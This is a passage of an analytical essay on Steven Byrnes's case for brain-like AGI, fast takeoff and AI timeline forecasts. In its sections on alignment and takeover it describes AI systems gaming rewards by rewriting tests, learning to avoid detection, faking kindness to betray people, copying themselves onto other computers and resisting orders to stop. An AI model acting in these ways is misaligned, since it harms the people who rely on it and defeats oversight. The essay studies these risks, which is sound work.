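5. Getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence will take little further research, perhaps 0 to 30 person-years.

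Byrnes concludes that going from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take two years at most, and might take no time at all if a single training run produced both. In the scenario *AI 2027*, by contrast, the same step takes millions of person-years of research. Many arguments for a fast takeoff depend on AI improving itself. Byrnes thinks this could happen, but that his conclusion does not depend on it, because a small human team could do the remaining work.

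### What the cortex and the genome show

The cortex contains about 100 million small repeating units, most with about six layers of cells. In the 1970s the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that they all perform the same basic operation. Later experiments gave this some support. Mriganka Sur and colleagues rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles sound, and that part developed some of the organisation of visual cortex. In people who have been blind since early childhood, the visual cortex becomes active when they read Braille. But cortical areas also differ in their cell types, wiring and layers, so the evidence fits a flexible common design better than an identical algorithm everywhere.

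The human genome has about 3 billion letters of two bits each, or 750 megabytes. Storing a single bit for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses would take about 17,000 times as much. The genome is therefore too small to specify each connection, and most connections must come from rules of growth and from learning. Those rules could still be extremely complicated, because 750 megabytes is a lot of space for a program. One commenter on Byrnes's essay pointed out that the genome has plenty of room for 20 separate innovations, each hard to discover. If the brain's algorithm is like that, researchers might find it one part at a time over many years.

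### Whether someone would have found it already

Companies have spent many billions of dollars on AI, and neuroscientists have studied the cortex for decades, so one might expect somebody to have found a much better algorithm if it existed. Byrnes concedes that highly profitable technologies rarely appear suddenly, years after people could have invented them. He offers a few exceptions, such as wheels on suitcases, and adds that statisticians were confused about cause and effect for decades before Judea Pearl and others supplied a simple framework. His best reply is that the brain already runs a learning algorithm that nobody understands. There is therefore something left to discover, but it may not outperform current methods on a computer.

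Byrnes also used the example of the Riemann hypothesis, which AI proved seventeen months later. A $1 million prize had failed to produce a proof, and he doubted that billions of dollars from companies would necessarily have done so either. He added that a proof might be hard to find and still look elegant afterwards.

The proof supports one part of Byrnes's argument. A problem can go unsolved for 167 years and then be solved within months, so a long record of failure is weak evidence of when success will come. But the proof is a poor example of a simple missing idea, because it is enormously long and appears to combine existing mathematics. Someone may still find a shorter one. Money also mattered more than Byrnes allowed, because the billions that companies spent on general-purpose AI paid for the model that found the proof. None of this shows whether the cortex has a simple algorithm.

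The proof is stronger evidence against another prediction in the same essay. Byrnes expected LLMs to help researchers find the new algorithm only as programming tools and search engines do, and doubted that they would ever be good enough to do research autonomously. Claude's work on the proof came much closer to autonomous research than he expected. LLMs might therefore find the brain's algorithm, or something better, before people do. But learning algorithms have no equivalent of a proof checker. Researchers can test one only by training a system with it, and a small test may not reveal what a large system would do.

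Byrnes had already given a second answer, that he hardly cares who makes the discovery because the greater danger begins afterwards. On 4 December 2026, two weeks after the proof, Byrnes (2026) restated in *My AGI safety research* his belief that human intelligence depends on a fairly uniform algorithm, centred on the cortex, that is different from LLMs and more powerful. He had copied that part from the previous year's review with minor updates.

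### Whether current AI already has the algorithm

A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* quoted Beren Millidge, who has worked in both neuroscience and AI, as writing that "ML models have basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". The commenter added that several newer designs perform about as well as the transformer, but none performs much better. This could mean that the design matters little once a network is large enough, in which case the cortex would be one more such design. Another commenter replied that these designs could have the same performance limit because people train them all in much the same way.

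Brain recordings support both sides, since networks and brains share some features and differ in many others. Millidge's view is harder to reconcile with the fact that a child learns to talk from less than a hundred-thousandth as much language as Llama 3 70B needed. If LLMs already have the cortex's main principles, the child's advantage must come from somewhere else, such as evolution or other parts of the brain.

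A researcher who had modelled the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that help select actions, suggested the latter. On this view, an LLM already resembles the cortex, and AGI will be an LLM with a few additions. Byrnes answered a similar suggestion by saying that AI researchers already know about the other ingredients, such as learning from rewards, and use them where they help. He therefore thinks the missing part must be in the cortex. But this follows only if LLMs are missing something that more training cannot supply, which is his third premise.

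Reinforcement learning might also lead an LLM to the brain's algorithm by accident. An LLM can combine simple operations in countless ways as it writes out its reasoning, and training rewards the combinations that work. Evolution found the brain's algorithm by trial and error, so training might too. Byrnes replies that people have designed every large-scale learning algorithm so far, from the perceptron to the transformer, by thinking and experimenting, and that blind search has at most adjusted a few settings.

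In *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026), he also argues that reinforcement learning changes LLMs less than their results suggest. In pretraining, a model learns up to about 17 bits from every token. In reinforcement learning, it may write 10,000 tokens and receive a single pass or fail, which provides at most one bit. Even so, a small change can have a large effect. If a problem takes 20 correct steps in a row and the model gets each step right 10% of the time, it will solve the problem about once in 10²⁰ attempts. If training raises the figure to 95%, it will succeed about 36% of the time, although it could already take each step before training.

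One commenter objected that some bits matter far more than others. A model's goals and general methods of reasoning might take up very little information, while facts about bakeries and capital cities take up a lot. This seems right, so a count of bits cannot show how much reinforcement learning has changed a model's goals or reasoning. Byrnes's separate evidence is that LLMs still reason in readable language. A mathematician's notes after years of study would make no sense to her teenage self, so he would expect a model that had changed as much to write notes that people could not follow. But a model could develop new concepts internally and still express its conclusions in ordinary words.

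### Whether development would be gradual

Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI from human feedback, made the best-known case for a gradual takeoff in 2018. He argued that before anyone builds an extremely useful machine, someone usually builds a worse version that is still worth having. Byrnes lists several ways a brain-like system could surpass people, including having more neurons, running faster and being copied many times. Someone who accepts Christiano's argument would reply that developers could use all these advantages earlier, to make up for the weaknesses of a system not yet at human level.

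Byrnes answers that progress would be gradual only if something held it back, and he cannot think what would. He also argues that once researchers understood the brain's algorithm in outline, they could look for the missing details in some 100,000 neuroscience papers. In July 2026 he added that LLMs improved through a long series of small steps mostly because they depend on data and computing power, and that brain-like AI would not repeat this pattern.

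Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research answered in the discussion below the essay that the first version of a brain-like algorithm might need 1,000 times as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime, and that improving it would take time. But companies with large data centres could run it anyway. Greenblatt therefore expects a system that does much of the work of AI research to appear on a big cluster more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU.

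Evolution gives some support to this. It works by small changes, most of which have to be useful when they appear, so a partial copy of the brain's algorithm should also be useful. Another commenter compared the problem to copying a modern steam engine. Engineers developed it from simpler engines that worked, but someone who copied it piece by piece might have nothing that ran until the last piece was in place. So researchers who copy the finished brain may not progress gradually, even though evolution probably did.

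The history of the game of Go points both ways too. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned only from playing itself, went from about the level of the world's 1,000th-best player to somewhat above the best between hours 15 and 40 of its training. But programmers had spent decades on weaker Go programs. Greenblatt estimates that going from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times as much computation. How long that would delay a brain-like AI depends on how much the first skilled version costs:

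| Cost of training the first skilled system | Cost of 300 times as much computation |
|---|---|
| About $28,000, if Byrnes is right | About $8 million |
| $100 million, on a large cluster | $30 billion |

The first row follows from Byrnes's guess that training would take a thousandth of the computation used for GPT-4, or about 2 × 10²² FLOP. An H100 can perform 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers. Ten of them, running at 20% of that speed and costing $2 an hour each, would need about two months. Hundreds of companies could pay $8 million the same week, while $30 billion might take years to raise and spend, so the fifth premise depends heavily on the fourth.

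It also depends on what counts as impressive. Byrnes counts from the point when brain-like AI can do valuable things that LLMs can't. Because LLMs can do far more now than in 2025, brain-like AI would have to be more capable to reach that point, and less work would then remain before superintelligence. This makes his estimate of 0 to 30 person-years more plausible, but it weakens the claim that superintelligence would arrive in a world much like today's. By then people would have lived with very capable LLMs for some time, and could have used them to improve their defences.

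In 2025 Greenblatt gave about a 3% chance to the extreme case, in which a small team with fewer than 32 H100s goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks. He thought it about 10% likely that a sudden advance worth at least two years of normal progress would come before AI could fully automate AI research. He estimated that takeoff would take six months to a few years, depending on how one measures it, which overlaps with Byrnes's range of zero to two years. They disagree more about how much warning people would get and whether a small group could build superintelligence.

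### A learning system trained by innate drives

Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The learning system, which includes the cortex and by his estimate makes up about 96% of the brain's volume, starts out knowing almost nothing. The steering system, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate drives that the genes build in, such as hunger, pain and the wish for other people's approval. Together they carry out a form of reinforcement learning:

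1. The learning system builds a model of the world by predicting what the person will see, hear and feel.
2. It comes up with a possible plan, such as eating an unfamiliar fruit.
3. Another learned part, the value function, estimates how good the result would be.
4. If the estimate is high enough, the person carries out the plan.
5. The steering system checks the result against the innate drives and sends a reward signal.
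6. The value function moves closer to the reward that actually came.

Suppose a child who has never seen a mango gives it a value of 0, and the mango's sweetness produces a reward of 1. If each taste closes half the gap between the value and the reward, the value rises to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875. The child now wants mangoes, although the child's genes specified only a liking for sweetness.

In a brain-like AI, programmers would write the reward function, the counterpart of the brain's steering system. They would not have to give it human drives, so the AI could learn as people do but want entirely different things. It could also act on a mistaken estimate of reward. A person who has never tried cocaine may give it a low value and avoid it, even though the drug would produce a strong reward. The reverse error would be dangerous in an AI, because if its value function overrated a plan to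 copy the AI onto other computers, the reward function could correct the estimate only after the copies had escaped.

### Why this would be harder to align than an LLM

Byrnes makes the case for this in *Foom & Doom 2*, also from June 2025, beginning with imitation. Pretraining on a text that contains a kind reply makes an LLM more likely to give that reply itself. A brain turns observation into behaviour less directly. Someone who watches a man queue for ice cream learns that the queue leads to ice cream, but joins it only if they want some. Similarly, a brain-like AI that watched people being kind would learn how kindness works without acquiring any wish to be kind. It could use that knowledge to win people's trust and betray them later.

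Byrnes thinks people often copy and care about one another because of particular social drives. He points to psychopaths, who can grow up among kind people without becoming kind and may learn from therapy mainly how to fake empathy. He expects a capable system without such drives to treat people like any other part of its surroundings, as things to use or work around.

Programmers could try to reward good behaviour directly, but reward functions tend to have loopholes. One program that was supposed to avoid losing at Tetris paused the game forever. A system rewarded when its software passes tests can rewrite the tests. If human supervisors give the rewards, they can punish only the misbehaviour they detect, so a system may learn to avoid getting caught. Programmers could also train a second network to recognise good behaviour, but a strong learner would search for actions that the second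 network wrongly classifies as good.

Continual learning adds another problem. A system that keeps changing its weights might pass every safety test in January and develop new ideas, and perhaps new goals, by June. A weaker AI could not easily supervise it by checking a few decisions, because each one might depend on months of learning that the supervisor had missed. In a later discussion, someone suggested repeating an LLM's character training as it learned. Byrnes replied that this training works because, in human writing, a promise to be honest usually comes before honest words. The further the weights move from their pretrained state, the less reason there is to expect the training to keep working.

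Greenblatt objects that developers could also give a brain-like system a large amount of human text to imitate, which might make it useful earlier and carry over some human habits. Byrnes doubts that this would help the system learn. A student who automatically repeated whatever she heard would be less likely to stop and ask what it meant. But developers might accept slower learning in exchange for better behaviour, and nobody can test either claim until the algorithm exists.

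LLMs are also losing some of the safety advantage Byrnes sees in them. In his account, pretraining produces mostly human-like behaviour, some of it nice and some not. Training on human preferences then favours whatever looks nice, and reinforcement learning on tasks favours whatever succeeds, including cheating. He wrote in 2025 that this last step was already making models lie and cheat more, and the Hugging Face break-in fits this concern. The difference between the two kinds of AI is therefore partly one of degree, and it shrinks as companies use more reinforcement learning.

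In the comments on his 2026 post about imitation, Byrnes was confident that LLMs could not do all three of wiping out humanity, inventing technology centuries ahead of ours and spreading through the galaxy. He was less confident that they could not do the first. He called brain-like AI a scarier and more likely danger, but wanted much more work on LLMs too. According to Shapira, Byrnes puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 90%.

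He is nevertheless more hopeful than Eliezer Yudkowsky about solving the problem. He argues that evolution could shape human goals only through drives that act during a person's life, whereas programmers would write those drives themselves. He also thinks a superintelligent system could care about how it acts as well as what it achieves, much as a person can want to be a good friend. He estimates that the human drives behind compassion and respect for norms would take only dozens to hundreds of lines of code, and he is trying to work out what those lines are, which nobody yet knows.

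### Hawkins's case for leaving out the old brain

In his 2021 book *A Thousand Brains*, Hawkins makes a similar distinction between the neocortex and the older parts of the brain but reaches a very different conclusion. He argues that the neocortex only learns a model of the world, and that fear, aggression and ambition come from the older parts. He compares the model to a map. A general can use it to plan an attack and a trader can use it to plan a sales trip, but the map contains neither goal. He thinks an intelligent machine would have no drives unless engineers added them, and he sees no reason they would build one that accepted a first instruction and then ignored an order to stop.

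Byrnes agrees that a copy of the cortex would not automatically be greedy or aggressive, but he replies that a learning system without any drives would not do anything useful, because it would have no basis for choosing what to think about or try. Engineers would have to replace the old brain with something, and nobody knows what replacement would be safe. A system could resist an order to stop without feeling ambition, because it can achieve more of almost any goal if it keeps running.

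Hawkins's own software, Monty, has a goal even though it has no hunger or fear. It chooses its movements to find out which object it is touching. That goal is harmless because it is narrow and Monty can do little else. Hawkins is right that a system limited to modelling the world would have less reason to seize power, but a ruthless general could still use its model.

The history of LLMs suggests that developers would train an artificial cortex to pursue tasks rather than leave it as a map that only represents the world. A pretrained LLM mostly continues text, but companies soon trained such models to pursue tasks for hours at a time because customers found agents more useful. Developers would have the same incentive with an artificial cortex.

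### Using the brain to make AI safer

In *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), Patrick Mineault and colleagues take a more positive view of the brain. They note that people are the only known example of general intelligence, and that most people cope with unfamiliar situations, explore safely, understand what others mean and cooperate. If the brain's design explains these abilities, engineers may be able to copy them. The paper assesses seven approaches, including training AI on brain recordings, working out which goals the brain's learning serves, and using neuroscientists' methods to examine artificial networks.

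Some of this has worked in vision. In 2020 Joel Dapello and colleagues put a fixed model of the first stage of the visual cortex at the front of ordinary image networks. This made the networks harder to fool with images altered slightly to mislead them. More reliable vision is useful for safety, since an attacker could use such images against a driverless car, but it doesn't make a system care about people.

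Studying the brain's goals and rewards is closer to that problem and to Byrnes's own research. Other approaches in the paper, such as designing AI around theories of how people think, could speed up the development he fears. He hopes the details of the cortex's algorithm will be the last thing neuroscientists discover, because those details would help people build AGI much more than they would help make it safe. He complains that researchers who want to replace LLMs with something more powerful often promote their work as making AI more controllable or robust, though he thinks most of them are sincere.

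The two aims are hard to separate completely, since a system that copes better with unfamiliar situations is both safer and more capable. Research on social drives carries less risk of making AI more capable. Code for compassion would be of little use without a brain-like learning algorithm to train with it, but it would be badly needed if someone found one.

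## What the dispute implies for timelines

The skills that current AI lacks may come from improving LLMs, or they may need a new approach, perhaps a brain-like one. Nobody can yet tell which, so a forecast of when AI will become dangerous has to combine an estimate for each case. People can already misuse AI to do serious harm, so "dangerous" here means that AI could cause a lasting loss of human control.

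### Combining the two cases

The chance of dangerous AI by a given year is

P = c × p₁ + (1 − c) × p₂

Here c is the probability that current methods are enough. If they are, the chance of dangerous AI by that year is p₁. If something new is needed, the chance is p₂. Suppose that for 2030 p₁ is 70% and p₂ is 20%. These numbers are invented, but they show how the forecast depends on c:

| Confidence that current methods are enough | Risk from current methods | Risk from a new approach | Total by 2030 |
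|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 42% | 8% | 50% |
| 20% | 14% | 16% | 30% |
| 0% | 0% | 20% | 20% |

Someone whose confidence in current methods falls from 60% to 20% should lower their forecast of dangerous AI by 2030 from 50% to 30%. Even someone with no confidence in current methods should put the risk at 20%, because somebody might find the necessary new approach by then. A forecast near zero therefore assumes both that LLMs will not lead to dangerous AI and that nobody will find what is missing in time, and arguments about the limits of LLMs support only the first assumption.

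The line between the cases is blurred, since a transformer with a good method for updating its own weights could count as either. Some doubts concern how fast AI will progress rather than whether it differs in kind from the brain. For example, Dettmers's forecast that gains from scale will end by 2027 is mainly a reason to lower p₁.

### The evidence for current methods

The best-known measure of AI progress is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

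If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows tenfold in a year. At that rate it would pass 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, around September 2028. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum essay from early 2026, found the same tenfold pace. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of compute spending, but growth had not slowed by November.

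Measurement errors matter less than one might expect. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty in how long each task takes people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3, but at the current pace that would move a forecast by only about four months. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take people two minutes. Early models' time horizons may therefore have risen quickly through that range without the models improving much. This makes the older part of the trend a poor guide, but the problem matters less for tasks that take hours.

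It is less clear whether the tasks represent real work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures. These mostly cover programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. METR's update also included tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful. Kinniment and colleagues do report improvement on hard-to-score tasks, but from a lower level.

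Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR's trend with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the trend implied horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant 33-fold gap would be only about five doublings, a delay of 18 months. But Naam found that the gap at OpenAI was growing, which would make the delay longer.

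### The AI Futures Project's update

On 10 November the AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, sharply shortened its forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). All of the forecasters now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They define this milestone as the point when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that a later milestone, AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, will arrive before 2028. In August even the forecaster with the shortest timelines gave a superhuman AI researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

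They changed their minds mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast. The most aggressive version of their August model had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November. They then forecast the superhuman AI researcher in several ways:

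| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Their full model, keeping only the runs that match the 1.7 figure | February 2027 |
| A straight-line projection of "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| A projection of how much of its research Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| A projection of how much staff say AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the methods are not independent. Several draw on METR's assessment or on data from Anthropic, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also warned that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in more than one way. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and said their modelling might contain errors. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks they are right about the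 direction but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

Past forecasts give reasons to be cautious about both short and long timelines. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. But Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and found that forecasters with excellent records in geopolitics, AI experts and the public had all expected slower progress. Among the groups Todd examined, the leaders of AI companies were almost the only ones who had been too optimistic, and they were off only slightly.

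These projections all extend trends in LLMs, so they are mainly evidence about p₁ and weaker evidence about c. Steven Byrnes expects LLMs to keep improving up to a ceiling set by what people already know, so someone who agrees with him could accept every point on METR's graph so far. Work that requires judgement or new concepts would be a better test, and current models are weakest at it. Still, the results of 2026 should make doubters somewhat more confident that current methods are enough. If someone began the year 20% confident of this, and considers these results twice as likely if current methods are enough than if they are not, that confidence should rise to 33%. In the example, this would raise the total risk by 2030 from 30% to about 37%.

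### Christiano's three-year warning

Paul Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026. In November he began a series of lectures in Toronto by warning of a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", as Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless*. He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursue their own goals and make the decisions that matter on Earth. Anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military.

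Christiano has given several probabilities, which answer different questions:

- **Superintelligence within a year:** Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports a one-in-three chance that AI could be powerful enough to overthrow the government, if nobody slows development.
- **A takeover within a year:** He puts this at about 10%, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*.
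- **A takeover within three years:** EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) gives a figure close to 50% if AI companies take no proactive steps.

The first two differ because a system able to take over might not do so. If a takeover requires superintelligence of that kind, his numbers imply about a 30% chance that a takeover would follow within the year. He shares the worry that training teaches models to game their grading, as Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'*.

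These are one expert's judgements, and they depend partly on the same acceleration at the leading companies that influenced the AI Futures Project. They carry some extra weight because Christiano long argued against expecting a sudden leap. Gradual progress can still be fast, so that view is consistent with expecting a takeover soon.

### Researchers who expect a new approach

Byrnes wrote in *Foom & Doom 1* in June 2025 that AGI was "probably 5–25 years" away, or between 2030 and 2050, but added that nobody really knows. In December 2026 he still held that LLMs lack the brain's more powerful learning algorithm. He expects takeoff to last two years at most, which makes his dates less reassuring.

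Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, left Meta after 2025 to found a company that pursues an alternative to LLMs, mainly because he thinks text leaves out most of what people and animals know about the physical world. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes (about 2 megabytes a second over 16,000 waking hours), which is comparable to all the text used to train a large LLM. LeCun wants AI to learn from video by predicting the outline of what will happen rather than every pixel, and then to plan with the resulting model of the world. In January 2025 he predicted that LLMs would remain the leading approach for another three to five years. Shortly before, he had said that human-level AI was quite possible within five to ten years if his plans worked. He does not expect it to be dangerous, because he thinks engineers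 can build limits into its goals.

Richard Sutton, another Turing Award winner and a founder of reinforcement learning, objects that LLMs learn what a person would say rather than what will happen. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that an LLM has no goal in the world, so in ordinary use it gets no feedback on whether it did the right thing. He wants systems that act, see the results and keep learning throughout their lives. In a talk he gave about ten years before the interview, he put the chance of human-level AI at 25% by 2030 and 50% by 2040.

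A much more sceptical post on the Effective Altruism Forum in October 2025 put the chance of AGI by 2032 at well under 0.1%. It argued that AGI must cope with new situations and learn from as few examples as people do, that LLMs do neither, and that benchmarks hide this because they mostly contain tasks that software can grade. It also listed confident predictions that had failed, such as Hinton's 2016 forecast that AI would replace radiologists within five years.

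METR's results on judgement still support the point about benchmarks, but the probability is hard to defend. The author claimed to be at least 95% confident that the chance of AGI was under 0.1%. If the chance were even 10% in the other 5% of cases, that alone would add 0.5 percentage points, five times the author's limit. Part of the argument is also out of date. In the discussion, the author said that an LLM would have a novel idea if it could read the mathematical literature and come up with new proofs. Models were doing this within a year. Other commenters replied that AI could replace much of people's work even if it learned less efficiently than they do, because it is faster and cheaper.

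Someone can doubt LLMs and still think general intelligence may arrive soon. Byrnes, LeCun and Sutton all reject LLMs as the route to it, yet all have given estimates that include the early 2030s.

### Whether companies would find the new approach

The blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, argued in 2026 that people would not be safe from dangerous AI even if building it required a new approach. In his view, AI companies are content to keep scaling because it works. If scaling stopped working, they could all turn their researchers and computers to finding a better approach, and a search on that scale would probably find one if it exists.

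If LLM progress stalls, AI could still become dangerous through a new method. The world now has far more AI researchers and computing power than when a small team introduced the transformer in 2017, so more people are looking for the next idea. A stall would also make companies more willing to bet on unproven methods.

One objection is that companies are already looking for a better method. Competition gives them good reason to do so now, and LeCun's company is one of several that exist to do this. If so, a stall in LLM progress would add less effort than Alexander supposes. It could even reduce the effort, since investors who had paid for ever larger LLMs might withdraw their money. More effort also does not guarantee a new idea, as neuroscientists have studied the cortex for decades without finding its algorithm.

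A reader of Alexander's essay complained more generally that people who forecast AGI seldom explain why their predictions should do better than the many failed ones about other technologies. Fusion power, for example, has fallen short of predictions despite decades of money and talent. But AI researchers can often test thousands of designs cheaply, which fusion researchers could not do.

A stalled field might therefore recover in two years or in twenty. Alexander's argument is a reason to keep p₂ well above zero, but not a basis for estimating when the recovery would come.

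### Whether current AI could speed up the search

If LLMs can do AI research, the two cases are not fully separate, because LLMs could help find their own replacement. The best evidence for this is METR's estimate that AI has considerably sped up Anthropic's progress. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

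Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the process into a loop:

1. More capable AI does more and better research work.
2. The extra work adds to the total research effort, which also depends on computing power for experiments.
3. The extra effort produces more capable AI, and the loop starts again.

Davidson thinks METR's findings greatly strengthen the first step. The second step remains uncertain. Progress has roughly doubled without a shortage of computing power, which refutes the strongest claims that computing power would hold research back, but a shortage could still appear later. Some new methods may also show their value only in very large training runs, in which case a company could not discover them by thinking harder about small runs.

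If Byrnes was right in June 2025 that AGI was 5 to 25 years away, then 3.5 to 23.5 years remained in December 2026. Doubling the pace of the search from then on would halve that, so AGI would arrive roughly between late 2028 and late 2038.

Byrnes would not accept the calculation, because he expects LLMs to help only modestly in the search. The Riemann proof suggests he underestimates them. But METR measured progress in improving LLMs, and much of that work is writing code and running experiments with clear scores. Finding a new approach depends more on judging which odd idea deserves a month of work. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful, which suggests models are still poor at this kind of judgement. They might make up for it by trying very many ideas, especially if testing the right algorithm takes only a few chips.

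### Limits on computing power

Governments could try to delay dangerous AI by limiting large data centres or training runs. Whether this works depends on how much computation dangerous AI needs.

If dangerous intelligence needs a vast amount of computation, as Cotra's biological anchors implied, limits on computation can work. At the speeds assumed earlier, training a model with 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days takes about 29,000 H100s, which draw 20 megawatts before cooling. A company cannot easily hide a data center that size, and only a few companies make the chips. But a fixed limit would weaken with time. If algorithms become six times as efficient every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take less than 10²⁵ FLOP about 15 months from now. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit or slow the improvement in algorithms. According to Patel, Christiano wants AI companies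 to pause work on algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets.

These limits fail if a small machine is enough. Byrnes guesses that training a human-level system would take about 2 × 10²² FLOP, 500 times less than a limit of 10²⁵. A limit low enough to stop it would also cover models much smaller than Llama 3 70B, and regulators would have to watch every organisation with a few dozen good chips. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes estimates that tens of thousands of groups around the world could train such a system once the method was known. He thinks knowing where the giant data centres are would help governments only marginally.

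In the earlier example, suppose computing limits removed all the risk from current methods by 2030 and had no effect on a new approach. The total risk would fall from 50% to 8% for someone with 60% confidence in current methods, and from 30% to 16% for someone with 20% confidence. People who doubt current methods should thus expect computing limits to reduce risk less and leave more of it.

Limits on computation might still help with a new approach if its first version were inefficient. If that version needed 1,000 times the computation of a human lifetime, as Ryan Greenblatt suggested it might, it would take about 10²⁷ FLOP, well above any limit under discussion. The limit would cover the first version and give people time to prepare before more efficient ones appeared. But it would also give developers a reason to find more efficient algorithms, so it could speed up the research that makes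 it less effective.

Byrnes thinks public campaigns have a similar problem, because most target LLMs and can help the researchers who want to replace LLMs. Those researchers test ideas on small models and publish openly. He sees their work as the main route to AGI and thinks regulators have almost no chance of stopping it. He thinks a deliberate slowdown would require a group with a large lead to keep its algorithm secret and use that lead for testing, which he expects to gain months at best.
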